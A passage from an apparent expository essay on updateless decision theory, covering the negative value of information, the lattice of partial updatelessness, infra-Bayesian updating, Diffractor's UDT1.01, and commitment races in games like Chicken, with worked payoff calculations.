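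| Planner: computes the digit, answers the host and still pays Omega | $200 | $450 | 200q + 450(1 − q) | $325 |

The ignorant agent does better than the updateful one if

100q + 450(1 − q) > 200q, that is, if q < 9/11

or about 82%. At q = 1/2, an updateful agent that hadn't yet computed the digit would give up as much as $175 to make sure that it never did. For this agent, free information has a negative value, which the theorem seemed to rule out.

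The planner earns $100 more than the ignorant agent in the quiz and does just as well against Omega, so it does better overall for any q between 0 and 1. Knowing the digit doesn't hurt the planner because it decided beforehand when to use the digit.

### Whether an updateless agent ever needs to stay ignorant

Yudkowsky had an agent like the planner in mind when he objected that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. He allowed one exception, when somebody deliberately punishes the agent for having learned something. For instance, the planner would guess the digit if the quiz host charged $150 for computing it. Yudkowsky added that anyone who punishes agents in this way should lose by it, since otherwise the behaviour would not be perverse.

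Soto agreed, and noted that an updateless agent can even decide, from its prior, to behave like an updateful one. But it can't later change its mind about which updateful strategy looks best. The difficulty is therefore deciding, before learning anything, which actions should depend on which information.

The planner found this easy because it knew which two games it might play. A complete list of the situations where the digit is useful, or of those where using it costs money, would also have been enough. An agent that has neither list needs a default for situations it didn't foresee. If it ignores the digit by default, it may have to guess when it finds a safe that opens to anyone who correctly enters "even" or "odd". If it uses the digit by default, it will refuse the next predictor that offers a bet like Omega's in an unfamiliar form.

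The agent also needs a sound prior. Suppose its prior gives everyone who claims to be Omega a 90% chance of being honest, independently of all the others. A policy of paying then seems to be worth

0.9 × 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $400

If everyone who asks for the money is a fraud, the agent keeps losing $100 every time the digit is even. Under this prior, a thousand frauds in a row are no evidence about the next person. An updateful agent with the same prior would refuse to pay from the start, but because it knows the digit is even, not because it has learned that the people asking are frauds.

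Soto agreed that it helps if the prior allows for dishonest Omegas and for the possibility that it has left something out, but argued that "eventually your prior needs to end", probably long before the agent knows enough to commit itself to anything forever. So the agent still has to rely on its existing beliefs to choose which information to use, as Soto had found in the 2023 work with Demski.

A commenter thought that software could avoid the problem. Whenever a program calculates that some information has negative value, the calculation must include at least one case where the program would misuse the information. The program could then commit to handling that case better, at worst by doing what it would have done without the information.

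This works for the quiz and the mugging, because the updateful agent can see that it is about to throw away $450 in the first and promise to pay Omega in the second. Soto replied that it can't work for every prior, because the program finds only the misuses that its current beliefs let it foresee, and it can't search for the rest without being influenced by what it finds. But Soto allowed that the problem might be solvable for particular priors, including the ones people have.

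Yudkowsky is right that an ideal updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, but his argument doesn't show how to build one. It assumes a prior that already contains sensible estimates of how each piece of information will affect everyone who might be predicting the agent. Soto claims that real agents will have to act on priors that lack such estimates.

It is also unclear whether updateless or updateful agents would last longer. Soto compares an agent that stakes everything on its prior to a gambler who maximises expected wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets on it pay even money. A gambler who stakes everything on heads increases their expected wealth by 20% with every toss, but has only a 0.6% chance of still having any money after ten tosses. Gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, which here means staking a fifth of their money each time, have lower expected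 wealth but don't go broke. Updateful agents might similarly outlast updateless ones, because they can always respond to what has actually happened. But they might also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them, and Soto didn't know which effect would be stronger.

### The lattice of partial updatelessness

An agent can also be updateless about some things and not others. In a post of 10 February 2024, Soto arranges the possibilities in a lattice, where some options rank above others but many pairs have no ranking. By the post's definition, which is broader than the usual one, an agent "updates on" a fact if any of its actions would be different had the fact been different. The planner therefore counts as updating on the digit, because its answer to the quiz host depends on the digit, even though it chose this policy from its prior.

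Suppose there are only three facts to learn: how a coin landed, whether a digit is even, and what a rival has decided. The agent can commit to ignoring any subset of these facts, which gives eight possible commitments. If it ignores none of them, it is completely updateful. If it ignores all three, it does the same thing whatever happens. Ignoring the coin and the digit is more updateless than ignoring only the coin, but ignoring only the coin is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the digit. A designer therefore can't choose how updateless to make an agent on a single scale.

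Several proposals correspond to points in this lattice. One kind of agent updates on computations but ignores observations, which are one class of facts. The open-minded agents described by Macé and colleagues ignore new facts but take new concepts into account.

There are infinitely many facts, so an agent can't go through them one at a time. It has to commit to a program that sorts facts into those it will use and those it won't. There are more ways to divide up an infinite list than there are programs, so the agent can't express most of the possible commitments. The program could be a simple rule such as "ignore any fact that mentions Omega", which is easy to predict but crude. Or it could run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each fact and let the copy decide. That is more discriminating, but the copy has to understand a fact to judge it, and understanding it may already cause the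 harm that ignoring it was meant to prevent.

An agent may also not know how a given program would sort the facts. If it studies the program to find out, it is already learning things that might be harmful. At each step it has to choose between studying the options further and committing to one of them.

One limitation of the lattice is that neither "ignore the digit" nor "use the digit" describes the planner's policy in the quiz, because the planner uses the digit in one game and ignores it in the other. One could list "the digit when the host asks" and "the digit when Omega asks" as separate items, but that again requires knowing the games in advance. A commenter proposed subtler commitments, such as ignoring a fact with a certain probability, or updating on five facts only if at least three of them are true. Soto agreed that the formalism could be extended to include randomised commitments.

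Soto doubted that refining the formalism would help anyone decide how updateless to be, and thought it more useful to look for rough patterns, such as areas of thought where new discoveries are usually safe to act on. Superintelligences might find that these patterns work very well, but Soto gave less than even odds that most superintelligences would settle on the same place in the lattice.

### How infra-Bayesianism combines the two

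Learning theory offers a more technical way to approach the conflict. The question becomes whether a single agent can do well in every environment in a given class, rather than whether it does well according to its prior. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of an agent that knew from the start which environment it was in. A class is learnable if some agent's average regret shrinks towards zero over time in every environment in the class.

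Not every class is learnable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which will lock it forever in a room with nothing of value. If the class includes both possibilities and the agent has no evidence about which door this is, no agent can be sure of avoiding a permanent loss. Learning theorists call such a mistake a trap and usually prove their results for classes without traps.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. Ordinary Bayesian learning works well when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but the real world is too complicated to fit in any agent's head. Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, set out to deal with this problem and found that their solution also leads naturally to a version of UDT. (Vanessa Kosoy is an AI alignment researcher whose research programme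 is based on learning theory. The two now recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.)

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments. It might include, for example, every environment in which even-numbered days are sunny, with no restriction on the weather on odd-numbered days. The agent can learn this pattern without having any theory of the other days, because it prepares for the worst that they could bring. Formally, it scores a policy π against a set of environments Ψ by

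min_{e∈Ψ} E_{π,e}(u)

which is the expected utility of π in whichever environment e is worst for it. It then chooses the policy with the highest score.

Judging each policy by its worst environment lets a set of environments imitate a predictor. Each environment needs to respond only to the agent's actions, not to its policy, but different policies can have different worst environments. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses the Nirvana trick to make the worst environment the one where the prediction is correct. For counterfactual mugging with a coin, the set can include one environment in which Omega expects the agent to pay and another in which Omega expects it to refuse. In either environment, an agent that proves Omega wrong gets an infinite reward, called Nirvana.

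| Policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $450 | Infinite | $450 |
| Refuse on heads | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

Nirvana is a fictional infinite reward that the agent receives if Omega's prediction is wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case disregards any environment with an infinite reward, which leaves only the environments where Omega's prediction is correct, so it chooses to pay.

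So far this is planning in advance, as in UDT 1.1. The new part is what happens when the agent sees the coin land heads. An ordinary Bayesian would discard everything that might have happened on tails. An infra-Bayesian agent updates too, but it keeps two extra numbers for each environment, as Diffractor explains in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*. One is λ, the probability of reaching the present situation in that environment. The other is b, the share of the agent's expected utility that comes from histories where this situation never arises. The value of an action in that environment is

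λ × (expected utility from here on) + b

In the environment where Omega expects payment, λ is 1/2 and b is 1/2 × $1,000 = $500. Paying is therefore worth 1/2 × (−$100) + $500 = $450, and refusing is worth an infinite amount. In the environment where Omega expects refusal, λ is 1/2 and b is 0, so refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth an infinite amount. The worst cases are again $450 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent still pays after updating on heads.

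This makes the agent dynamically consistent, meaning its earlier and later selves always agree about what it should do. Diffractor writes that the new rule turns dynamic consistency into "a surprisingly trivial theorem". In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule. They described it as a partial ordering of policies, without the convex sets that Diffractor and Kosoy use.

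The agent learns through the same numbers. It can have several hypotheses, each a set of environments, and add up their worst cases, weighted by a prior. Suppose one hypothesis gave only a 0.001 probability to what the agent has seen. Its λ is then 0.001, so a choice that gains or loses $100 from here on changes its score by 10 cents. The hypothesis now has little effect on the agent's choices, as it would for a Bayesian. It regains its influence only if the present choice affects what happens elsewhere, as it does with Omega.

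### Which problems infra-Bayesianism leaves out

The Nirvana trick only works if the agent has some chance of proving a false prediction wrong. In the transparent Newcomb problem, Omega shows the agent a see-through box next to a $1,000 prize. The box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the box full, and is empty otherwise. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind does much better.

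In the environment where Omega expects the agent to take everything, the box is empty. The agent can't prove Omega wrong or get the infinite reward, and it receives only the $1,000. This environment is the worst case for every sensible policy, whatever the policy would do with a full box. All these policies score $1,000, so the agent has no reason to become the kind of agent that Omega rewards.

If Omega filled the box by accident even once in a million times, an agent that left the $1,000 behind would have some chance of proving a false prediction wrong. Nirvana would then rule out the bad environment, and the agent would choose correctly. Infra-Bayesians call a problem pseudocausal if they can express it this way. Counterfactual mugging and the termite letter are pseudocausal, but transparent Newcomb isn't. The simplest form of the theory needs additional machinery to represent predictions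 about situations that have no chance of occurring.

The learning results require classes without traps, so they don't cover an agent that could ruin itself permanently with one early choice. They also concern long-run averages, which a single encounter with Omega hardly affects. If an agent plays Omega many times, it can learn how Omega responds to its policy, because the agent sees tails about as often as heads. If they play only once, the agent depends on the hypotheses it started with.

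The two extra numbers also have a drawback, because calculating b requires the agent to know what it would have done in all the situations that didn't arise, though not what it will do next. The basic update rule also covers only observations, not the results of the agent's own calculations. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the later theory that Kosoy's interview is mainly about, gives an agent joint beliefs about the physical world and the results of computations.

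### UDT1.01 and the influence of past selves

Diffractor's 2024 series *UDT1.01* applies learning theory directly to UDT. It argues that research on UDT had stalled because the class of environments was far too rich. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards an agent for following exactly that policy in every conceivable situation and punishes any deviation. No agent can do well in all of these environments. An updateless agent that succeeds does so because somebody gave it a prior that concentrates on a much smaller, learnable class. On this view, the objection that an updateless agent isn't supposed to learn fails, because its designer has put what it would have needed to learn into the prior without explaining where that knowledge came from.

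Diffractor narrows the class by assuming that environments are locally affine. This means that changing the agent's action in one situation has the same effect on the probability of an observation elsewhere, whatever the agent does in other situations, so the effects of its actions add up. In the ten-step example that showed how impractical UDT 1.1 is, a general environment can respond differently to each of the 2^1023 policies, while a locally affine one can be described with about 4 million numbers.

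The assumption also makes it possible to measure influence. If switching the agent's action in situation h changes the probability of an observation at the start of its life by three percentage points, then h has an influence of 0.03 on the start. An agent can compare this with μ(h), the probability that it would get into situation h. Roughly, the agent should do what works best in its present situation if μ(h) is larger, and what its initial self would have wanted if the influence is larger. For example, the probability of any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses is about 0.001, so after such a sequence, an agent with an influence of 0.03 should do what its initial self would have wanted.

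An agent whose actions always had a large influence on what happens at the start would keep acting on its initial beliefs forever. This happens in the environment that requires one exact policy. However much the agent learns, it still thinks that it may be inside somebody's prediction and that any deviation would ruin everything. Diffractor thinks a belief the agent can never test should have only a limited effect on what the agent does.

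The strongest version of local affineness limits the demands automatically. Suppose each of 100 situations had an influence of 0.03 on the same observation. By choosing the right action in each, the agent could change the probability of the observation by 300 percentage points, which is impossible. So with two actions and two observations, the influences on any one observation can't add up to more than 1.

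This limits how often the agent defers to its initial self. The expected number of times it does so is the sum of μ(h) over the situations in which μ(h) is smaller than the influence. That sum must be smaller than the sum of the influences, which is at most 1. So an agent in such an environment should expect to sacrifice its present interests to its initial self no more than about once. But in histories that it considered very improbable, it might keep deferring forever.

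To rule that out, Diffractor suggests a stronger condition. Let h_i be the agent's first i observations, and let m(h_i) be the influence of its action at that point on some earlier situation. The condition is that

(1/n) × Σ m(h_i) / μ(h_i)

goes to zero as n grows, for every possible history and every earlier situation. The agent defers only when the ratio is above 1, so it can't defer more often than the average ratio allows. An agent that met this condition would gradually outgrow its foolish early commitments. Diffractor offers this as something that one might try to prove about a version of UDT, not as a result.

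These conditions formalize the hope that harmful information is rare. Soto, who saw the work before publication, called it promising but noted that it assumes few "information traps", facts the agent would be better off not learning. That assumption seems reasonable for an agent that meets Omega once in a long life, but much less so for one that constantly deals with others trying to predict it.

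### Learning to choose one action at a time

Local affineness makes the probabilities of observations simple, but expected utility can still be complicated. Diffractor's example is an agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent fights. Its expected utility is

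0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/16. Always fighting is worth nothing, and never fighting is worth 1/2.

An agent that chooses one action at a time can approach the best policy with little effort. It estimates its own p and works out whether fighting slightly more often would help. It fights if so and takes the safe reward if not, which means it fights whenever it estimates that p is below 1/4. A logical inductor predicting the agent will learn this pattern, and its estimate of p will settle very close to 1/4. The agent will then fight about a quarter of the time, without ever using a random number. In more complicated problems, this method may find a policy that no small change would improve but that isn't the best overall. Diffractor expected the method to do well in practice.

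The harder step is to include what the agent learns by thinking. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which a policy can list a response in advance, from unplanned ones. The results of the calculations the agent uses to choose its policy are unplanned. The agent could add these results to the list, but choosing responses to them would take further calculations, whose results would also be unplanned, so the list can never cover all of the agent's thinking.

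The agent therefore has to decide when to leave a choice to its better-informed future self. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* sketches a counterpart to the value-of-information theorem, arguing that a logical inductor will eventually believe it is better to think for longer before acting. The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that no action is worth more if the agent decides on it now than if it might decide on it later. This assumption fails if an opponent can see what the agent commits to today but isn't smart enough to predict what it will decide tomorrow, or if the agent can predict that its future self will misjudge the consequences.

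The algorithm that Diffractor calls UDT1.01 weighs four kinds of consideration, and it uses the beliefs of different past selves for different kinds.

- For the effects of an action on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, which arise when somebody predicted what it would do, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the prediction affected.
- For effects on histories that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which way things would go.
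- It also makes a correction for cases where a past self expected it to choose badly, for example because a commitment would have had more effect if the agent had made it early.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent would evaluate the $1,000 prize using its beliefs from just before it computed the digit. It would then still have given each answer a probability of about 1/2, so it would have favoured paying. This partly answers the question of how far back an agent's prior should go, since the date depends on which effect the agent is evaluating.

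An agent can override the wishes of any of these past selves if the present effects of an action turn out to matter much more than that self imagined. Diffractor compares this to a promise made when one life seemed to be at stake, which needn't be kept if the whole world turns out to be at stake. But the method assumes that one can pick out the moment before the agent knew something, which is harder when the agent's confidence in a digit rises gradually over a long calculation.

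Diffractor also borrows an idea from the infra-Bayesian update to make the calculation smaller. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to know what happens in other histories only to calculate b, a single amount of expected utility for each environment. Similarly, an agent might learn that refusing to reveal secrets generally helps, without working out which of its possible selves benefit. If past selves keep track only of how later actions affect their own expected utility, the example needs about 2,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The total still grows exponentially with the number of time steps. It would grow far more slowly if the agent could group similar situations, but Diffractor knew of no principled way to do this.

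The optimality result for UDT1.01 is that mixing a little of it into whatever the agent currently does in some situation helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The result depends on assumptions that Diffractor considered worryingly strong. Diffractor also couldn't plug a logical inductor directly into the algorithm. The fifth post covers a step towards this, a way for a logical inductor to have implicit beliefs about exponentially many possibilities. Diffractor had planned ten posts, with the algorithm itself in the eighth, but in December 2025 the series still consisted of the first five.

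## Whether updateless reasoning causes commitment races

Omega has nothing to gain from a counterfactual mugging, so an updateless agent can plan for Omega much as it would plan for the weather. Another agent with its own goals is harder to plan for, because it may also be choosing its policy updatelessly, and each agent would prefer that the other adapt.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents can end up racing to bind themselves, because once one has done so the others have to adjust. The post considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the present incentives came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. It will also give in to credible threats, even when they result from somebody else's bad behaviour. In everyday life reputation limits this, since a child who hands over lunch money to a bully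 can expect more bullying. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter.

### What committing first is worth

The standard example is Chicken, a game between two drivers on a collision course. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's payoff first.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
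| Agent dares | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |

In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees this in time to swerve and hasn't already thrown out their own.

Suppose the agent thinks that if it waits, the other driver will commit first. Waiting is then worth 0, because the best reply to a driver who can't swerve is to yield. Let p be the probability that the other driver hasn't committed yet and will yield on seeing the agent's commitment. Committing to dare is worth

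3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10

which is better than waiting if p is above 10/13, or about 77%. An agent that puts p at 0.8 expects to gain 0.4 by committing. If the other driver also puts it at 0.8, both commit and both get −10.

The fear of committing second affects the outcome here. If the drivers had to choose at the same moment and neither could commit in advance, an agent that thought the other driver was 80% likely to yield would expect a payoff of 0.8 from yielding and 0.4 from daring. It would therefore yield, and two such agents would get 1 each.

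Both drivers in the crash chose correctly by their own estimates. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, stresses in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that a policy can be the best one given what an agent knows when it chooses and still turn out badly. So even very intelligent agents might fight, although fighting leaves everyone worse off than some available deal.

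Agents can also end up in conflict without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

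Suppose the AIs have to divide ten units of computing power. The first can use only five units, and the second can use all ten. The Nash solution gives each of them five. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 3⅓ units to the first AI and 6⅔ to the second, so that each gets two-thirds of what it can use. If the first AI insists on the Nash solution and the second insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands add up to 11⅔ units, which is 1⅔ more than there are. When they meet years later, they go to war over a difference that a human mediator might easily settle.

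### Logical time

An agent is first in a commitment race if the other agent's choice depends on what it chooses, even if it acts later in time. A choice can depend on something the agent has only worked out by reasoning.

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski 2018) illustrates logical time with chess. A player considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, sees that the move loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real move depends on how the imagined game went, so it comes later in logical time. In the same way, an agent that predicts another agent's choice puts itself later in logical time than that choice.

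Deciding later is usually an advantage because the agent knows more, but in Chicken it can be a handicap. Suppose an agent thinks about the other driver and concludes that the driver is certain to dare. The agent's best reply is then to yield, even though it has observed nothing new. If the other driver could foresee this reasoning, it dares because it expects the agent to yield. An agent could even commit a century after its opponent and still have the advantage of committing first, provided that the opponent had predicted the commitment and adapted to it.

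This pressures an agent to commit before it has thought much about anybody else, because even a rough idea of the other side's incentives may make yielding look best.

Demski meant logical time as an aid to intuition and discouraged attempts to define it formally. One commenter asked when agents would have reason to use compatible notions of it. Without compatible notions, two agents could each believe they had moved first.

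### The argument that updateless agents will race

Demski applied these ideas to UDT in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, an earlier post that Kokotajlo links to. Demski argues that an updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game, because it loses nothing by deciding early if it can decide to wait. It wants to announce its commitments before anyone else does and also to understand how everyone will react to them.

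When two such agents meet, each has to study the other without letting what it finds change its policy. Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision", a phrase that Soto quoted in 2024. Demski also noticed that a whole policy is harder to choose than a single action, yet the agent has to choose it sooner and by simpler methods so that others can predict it.

One can set out the argument as four premises.

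1. Updateless agents choose their policies using early beliefs.
2. A policy that depends on the other agent's move invites exploitation.
3. The agents start from different priors.
4. Nothing coordinates them before they choose.

If all four hold, each agent may settle on daring because it expects the other to yield, and neither will back down when it learns it was wrong.

This shows that updateless agents can crash, but not that they usually will. If an agent's prior puts p at 0.7, committing to dare is worth 13 × 0.7 − 10 = −0.9, so the agent waits. The argument therefore also depends on agents being too optimistic early on about how readily others yield. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs, so such agents are possible, but nobody knows how common they would be.

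### Whether updatelessness is to blame

Updateful agents also race if they can bind themselves. The steering wheel calculation applies to any driver who can throw the wheel away, whether or not the driver is updateless.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. Two self-interested people share a desert island, and neither can hide their intentions from the other. One becomes someone who always carries out threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the bully forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to become someone who ignores threats, but not rational to ignore this one.

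Commitment races may even cause agents to become updateless. Kokotajlo argues that agents in a race have a strong incentive to make themselves updateless as soon as possible, because going updateless is like making many commitments at once. Macé and colleagues note that an agent known to be updateless has an advantage in a race over one that updates. With the payoffs above, the updateless agent gets 3 and the updateful agent gets 0. The choice between becoming updateless and staying updateful is therefore itself a game of Chicken, in which the agents crash if both become updateless and both have chosen to dare.

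Updatelessness does make a crash harder to avoid. An updateful agent with no means of binding itself will yield when it sees the other driver dare. An updateless agent whose policy is to dare will stick to it without signing a contract or throwing out its steering wheel. If it is also logically updateless, it won't yield even when it works out that the other driver will dare.

Open-minded updatelessness can also prevent some mistakes. DiGiovanni distinguishes careless commitments from those that agents make to gain bargaining power. If an agent insists on the Nash solution only because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution never occurred to it, open-minded updatelessness lets it reconsider. But an agent that wants to keep its bargaining power will still refuse to let its demand depend on the other's demand. Two such agents still face a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which each will dare if it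 thinks the other is likely enough to yield.

Agents race to commit because they can bind themselves and expect others to adapt, so updatelessness is not the root cause. UDT lets agents bind themselves without a separate commitment mechanism.

### Exploitation, priors and coordination

A commitment influences only those who find out about it. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, someone pointed out that a driver in a game of Chicken can counter an opponent's tactic of throwing away the steering wheel by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing away the wheel. The commenter suggested adding a scanner that beeps to indicate whether the other car has swerved, so the driver could still escape at the last minute.

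Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. The race continues because the drivers now compete to be the one without a scanner. For agents that predict each other by reasoning, refusing to simulate the other agent is the equivalent of wearing a blindfold. This protects an agent from exploitation, but the agent must then act on its prior, which is what led the two drivers to crash.

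The argument doesn't require the agents to start from different priors. In the example, both drivers put p at 0.8 and crash, because neither knows that they think alike. Two exact copies that know they are copies must either both dare, for −10 each, or both yield, for 1 each, so under UDT they yield. The danger is greatest for agents that are similar enough to make the same mistake but don't know they are similar.

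Commitment races are harder to escape when agents have different priors. Demski compares an updateless agent to someone who reasons from behind a veil of ignorance, as some moral philosophers recommend. An agent can coordinate with its other possible selves this way because they all share its prior, but separate agents may not share one. In practice, people hold similar beliefs because they have long experience of the same world, and an agent that goes back to its prior sets that experience aside. Demski asks how everyone can step behind the same veil when nobody can see which veil the others have chosen.

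If the drivers could coordinate before choosing, they could solve the problem by tossing a coin to decide who yields. Each would expect 1.5, and neither could gain by ignoring the result. But they have to agree to the toss before either has committed, and an optimistic driver has a reason to refuse, because with p at 0.95, committing to dare has an expected value of 2.35, more than the 1.5 from the coin toss.

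Thinking harder won't reliably help the agents coordinate either. Demski suggests that an agent works out what others will do by considering simpler versions of the situation, including the same game played by agents with less time to think. A single encounter then resembles a long series of games, which can help because players in a series can reward cooperation and punish defection. But repeated play can also sustain almost any outcome, including very bad ones, according to a well-known group of results called the folk theorem. The agents therefore still need a way to settle on the same good outcome.

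### Whether capable agents would converge

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that two superintelligences would race to commit. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he wrote that races occur only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed opponent. He had invented timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT, because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other would have to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended the same doubt about the idea that whoever moves first in logical time gets $9 out of $10. He expects sufficiently capable agents to play in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to be the more sophisticated player.

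This claim describes what a solution would look like, and Yudkowsky did not say he had derived it. He agreed in the same thread that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve.

Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. Everyone else who had tried to solve it seemed to be stuck at roughly the same point. Dai suggested that there may be no better approach than for each agent to try to win as cleverly as it can, with some trading and cooperation.

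Soto replied to Yudkowsky that some problems get harder as the solver gets smarter, even though it is usually sensible to expect a superintelligence to solve problems that defeat people. For example, a stronger Go player has a better chance of beating a given human, but no better chance of beating a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is like playing against a copy, because more capable agents find better ways both to cooperate and to trick each other.

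This answers the general argument that smarter agents will coordinate because they are smarter, but it doesn't show that they will fail. In Go one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas both drivers in Chicken want to avoid a crash, so they will use some of their growing ability to avoid it. Soto accepts that the ability to coordinate might grow faster than the ability to cheat, and says only that this is an extra assumption.

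A stronger reply concerns timing. Even if all superintelligences would eventually agree about how to bargain, they may commit before they become superintelligent. Kokotajlo points out that the race pushes agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, so they may be less wise than people in some relevant respects when they do it. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. (Kokotajlo recalls deciding to be updateless forever on first hearing of the idea, and being glad later that humans can't make such decisions stick.)

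DiGiovanni adds that sharing a decision theory isn't enough. Two agents that both try to follow UDT may describe the situation differently, notice different evidence, or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. They also can't simply discover the most effective way to bargain, because that depends on whom an agent expects to meet.

In later comments, Kokotajlo was more hopeful than the original post might suggest, expecting AIs to handle these situations at least as well as people do and noting that people manage tolerably. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai objected that current technology limits what exploiters can do to people. They have to keep their victims alive and working, and not so miserable that they rebel. A future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand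 over everything.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can easily resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until after it has made its own commitment. Less than a week later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster, but this weaker claim accepts that agents may race and end up with incompatible demands.

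### What selection favours

Competition might do what reasoning can't, by weeding out agents that commit recklessly. Whether it does depends on who else is around. Suppose a fraction c of agents always commit to daring, and the rest are cautious agents that yield to committed opponents and also yield to each other. When agents meet at random, their average payoffs are

committed: 3(1 − c) − 10c = 3 − 13c

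cautious: 1 × (1 − c) + 0 × c = 1 − c

Committed and cautious agents do equally well when c, the proportion of committed agents, is 1/6. Committed agents do better than cautious ones when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so selection would push the population towards that proportion. One meeting in 36 would then end in a crash. Making the crash worse lowers the proportion of committed agents but never brings it to zero.

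This supports a commenter's remark on Demski's post that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because the best choice depends on who the other players are. It also shows why Kokotajlo thinks bullying could stop benefiting the bullies. If enough agents have learned or evolved defences against exploitation, aggressive commitments mostly lead to damaging fights.

DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, since a wider range of agents will accept them, but doesn't think this rules out serious conflicts. An agent with unusual values might think an aggressive demand is worth the risk. Selection for fair demands also requires many encounters, and the first few powerful AIs may have only one or two that matter.

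Even if holding firm is advantageous, selection would not necessarily favour agents for being updateless, because an updateful agent that foresees the advantage can commit to the same policy and do just as well. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to the choices UDT recommends in problems with predictors, was reluctant to accept this point but found no good argument against it.

### Waiting before thinking about rivals

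The most direct remedy for bad early beliefs is to improve them before committing to anything, but an agent risks learning about its rivals in the process. Kokotajlo suggests that a young AI could put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it has studied bargaining in general and adopted a good way to bargain.

Even general game theory may not be entirely safe to learn, since it gives the agent some idea of what others will demand. But people seem to have learned a good deal about bargaining without ruining their prospects.

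### Conditional commitments

Instead of daring blindly or surrendering, an agent can make a conditional commitment, promising to cooperate if and only if the other agent has made the same promise. The economist R. Preston McAfee gave the well-known example of a program that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if that code matches its own exactly, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither can be exploited. An ordinary updateful agent could submit such a program, so this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on UDT.

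Conditional commitments remove the fear of being the only one to cooperate, so they work well when everyone wants the same outcome and needs only an assurance that the others will do their part. They don't settle disputes about which good outcome to choose, as in Chicken.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how the dispute can persist. In its example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting. In the first time slot, one person gets 3 and the other gets 1. In the second, these payoffs are reversed. In the third, both get 1. If the assistants pick different slots, the people don't meet and both get 0. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code.

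A flexible program asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that rigidly demands the other person's favourite. Suppose each person thinks the other will submit a flexible program with probability r, and otherwise a rigid one. A rigid program is worth 3r on average, while conceding the other person's favourite slot is worth 1 for certain, so being rigid is better if r is above 1/3. If both people think it is, both submit rigid programs and they don't meet. The programs can read each other perfectly, but this doesn't prevent the failure, because each owner chose a program without knowing what the other would submit.

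### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's remedy makes it unprofitable to demand too much. Suppose two agents have to divide $10, and the first makes a demand that the second can accept or reject. If the second agent rejects it, both get nothing. If the second agent considers $5 fair, it accepts a larger demand with a probability just low enough that the first agent gets less than $5 on average.

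| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Expected value to the one demanding | Expected value to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | Just under 5/6 | Just under $5.00 | Just under $3.33 |
| $9 | Just under 5/9 | Just under $5.00 | Just under $0.56 |

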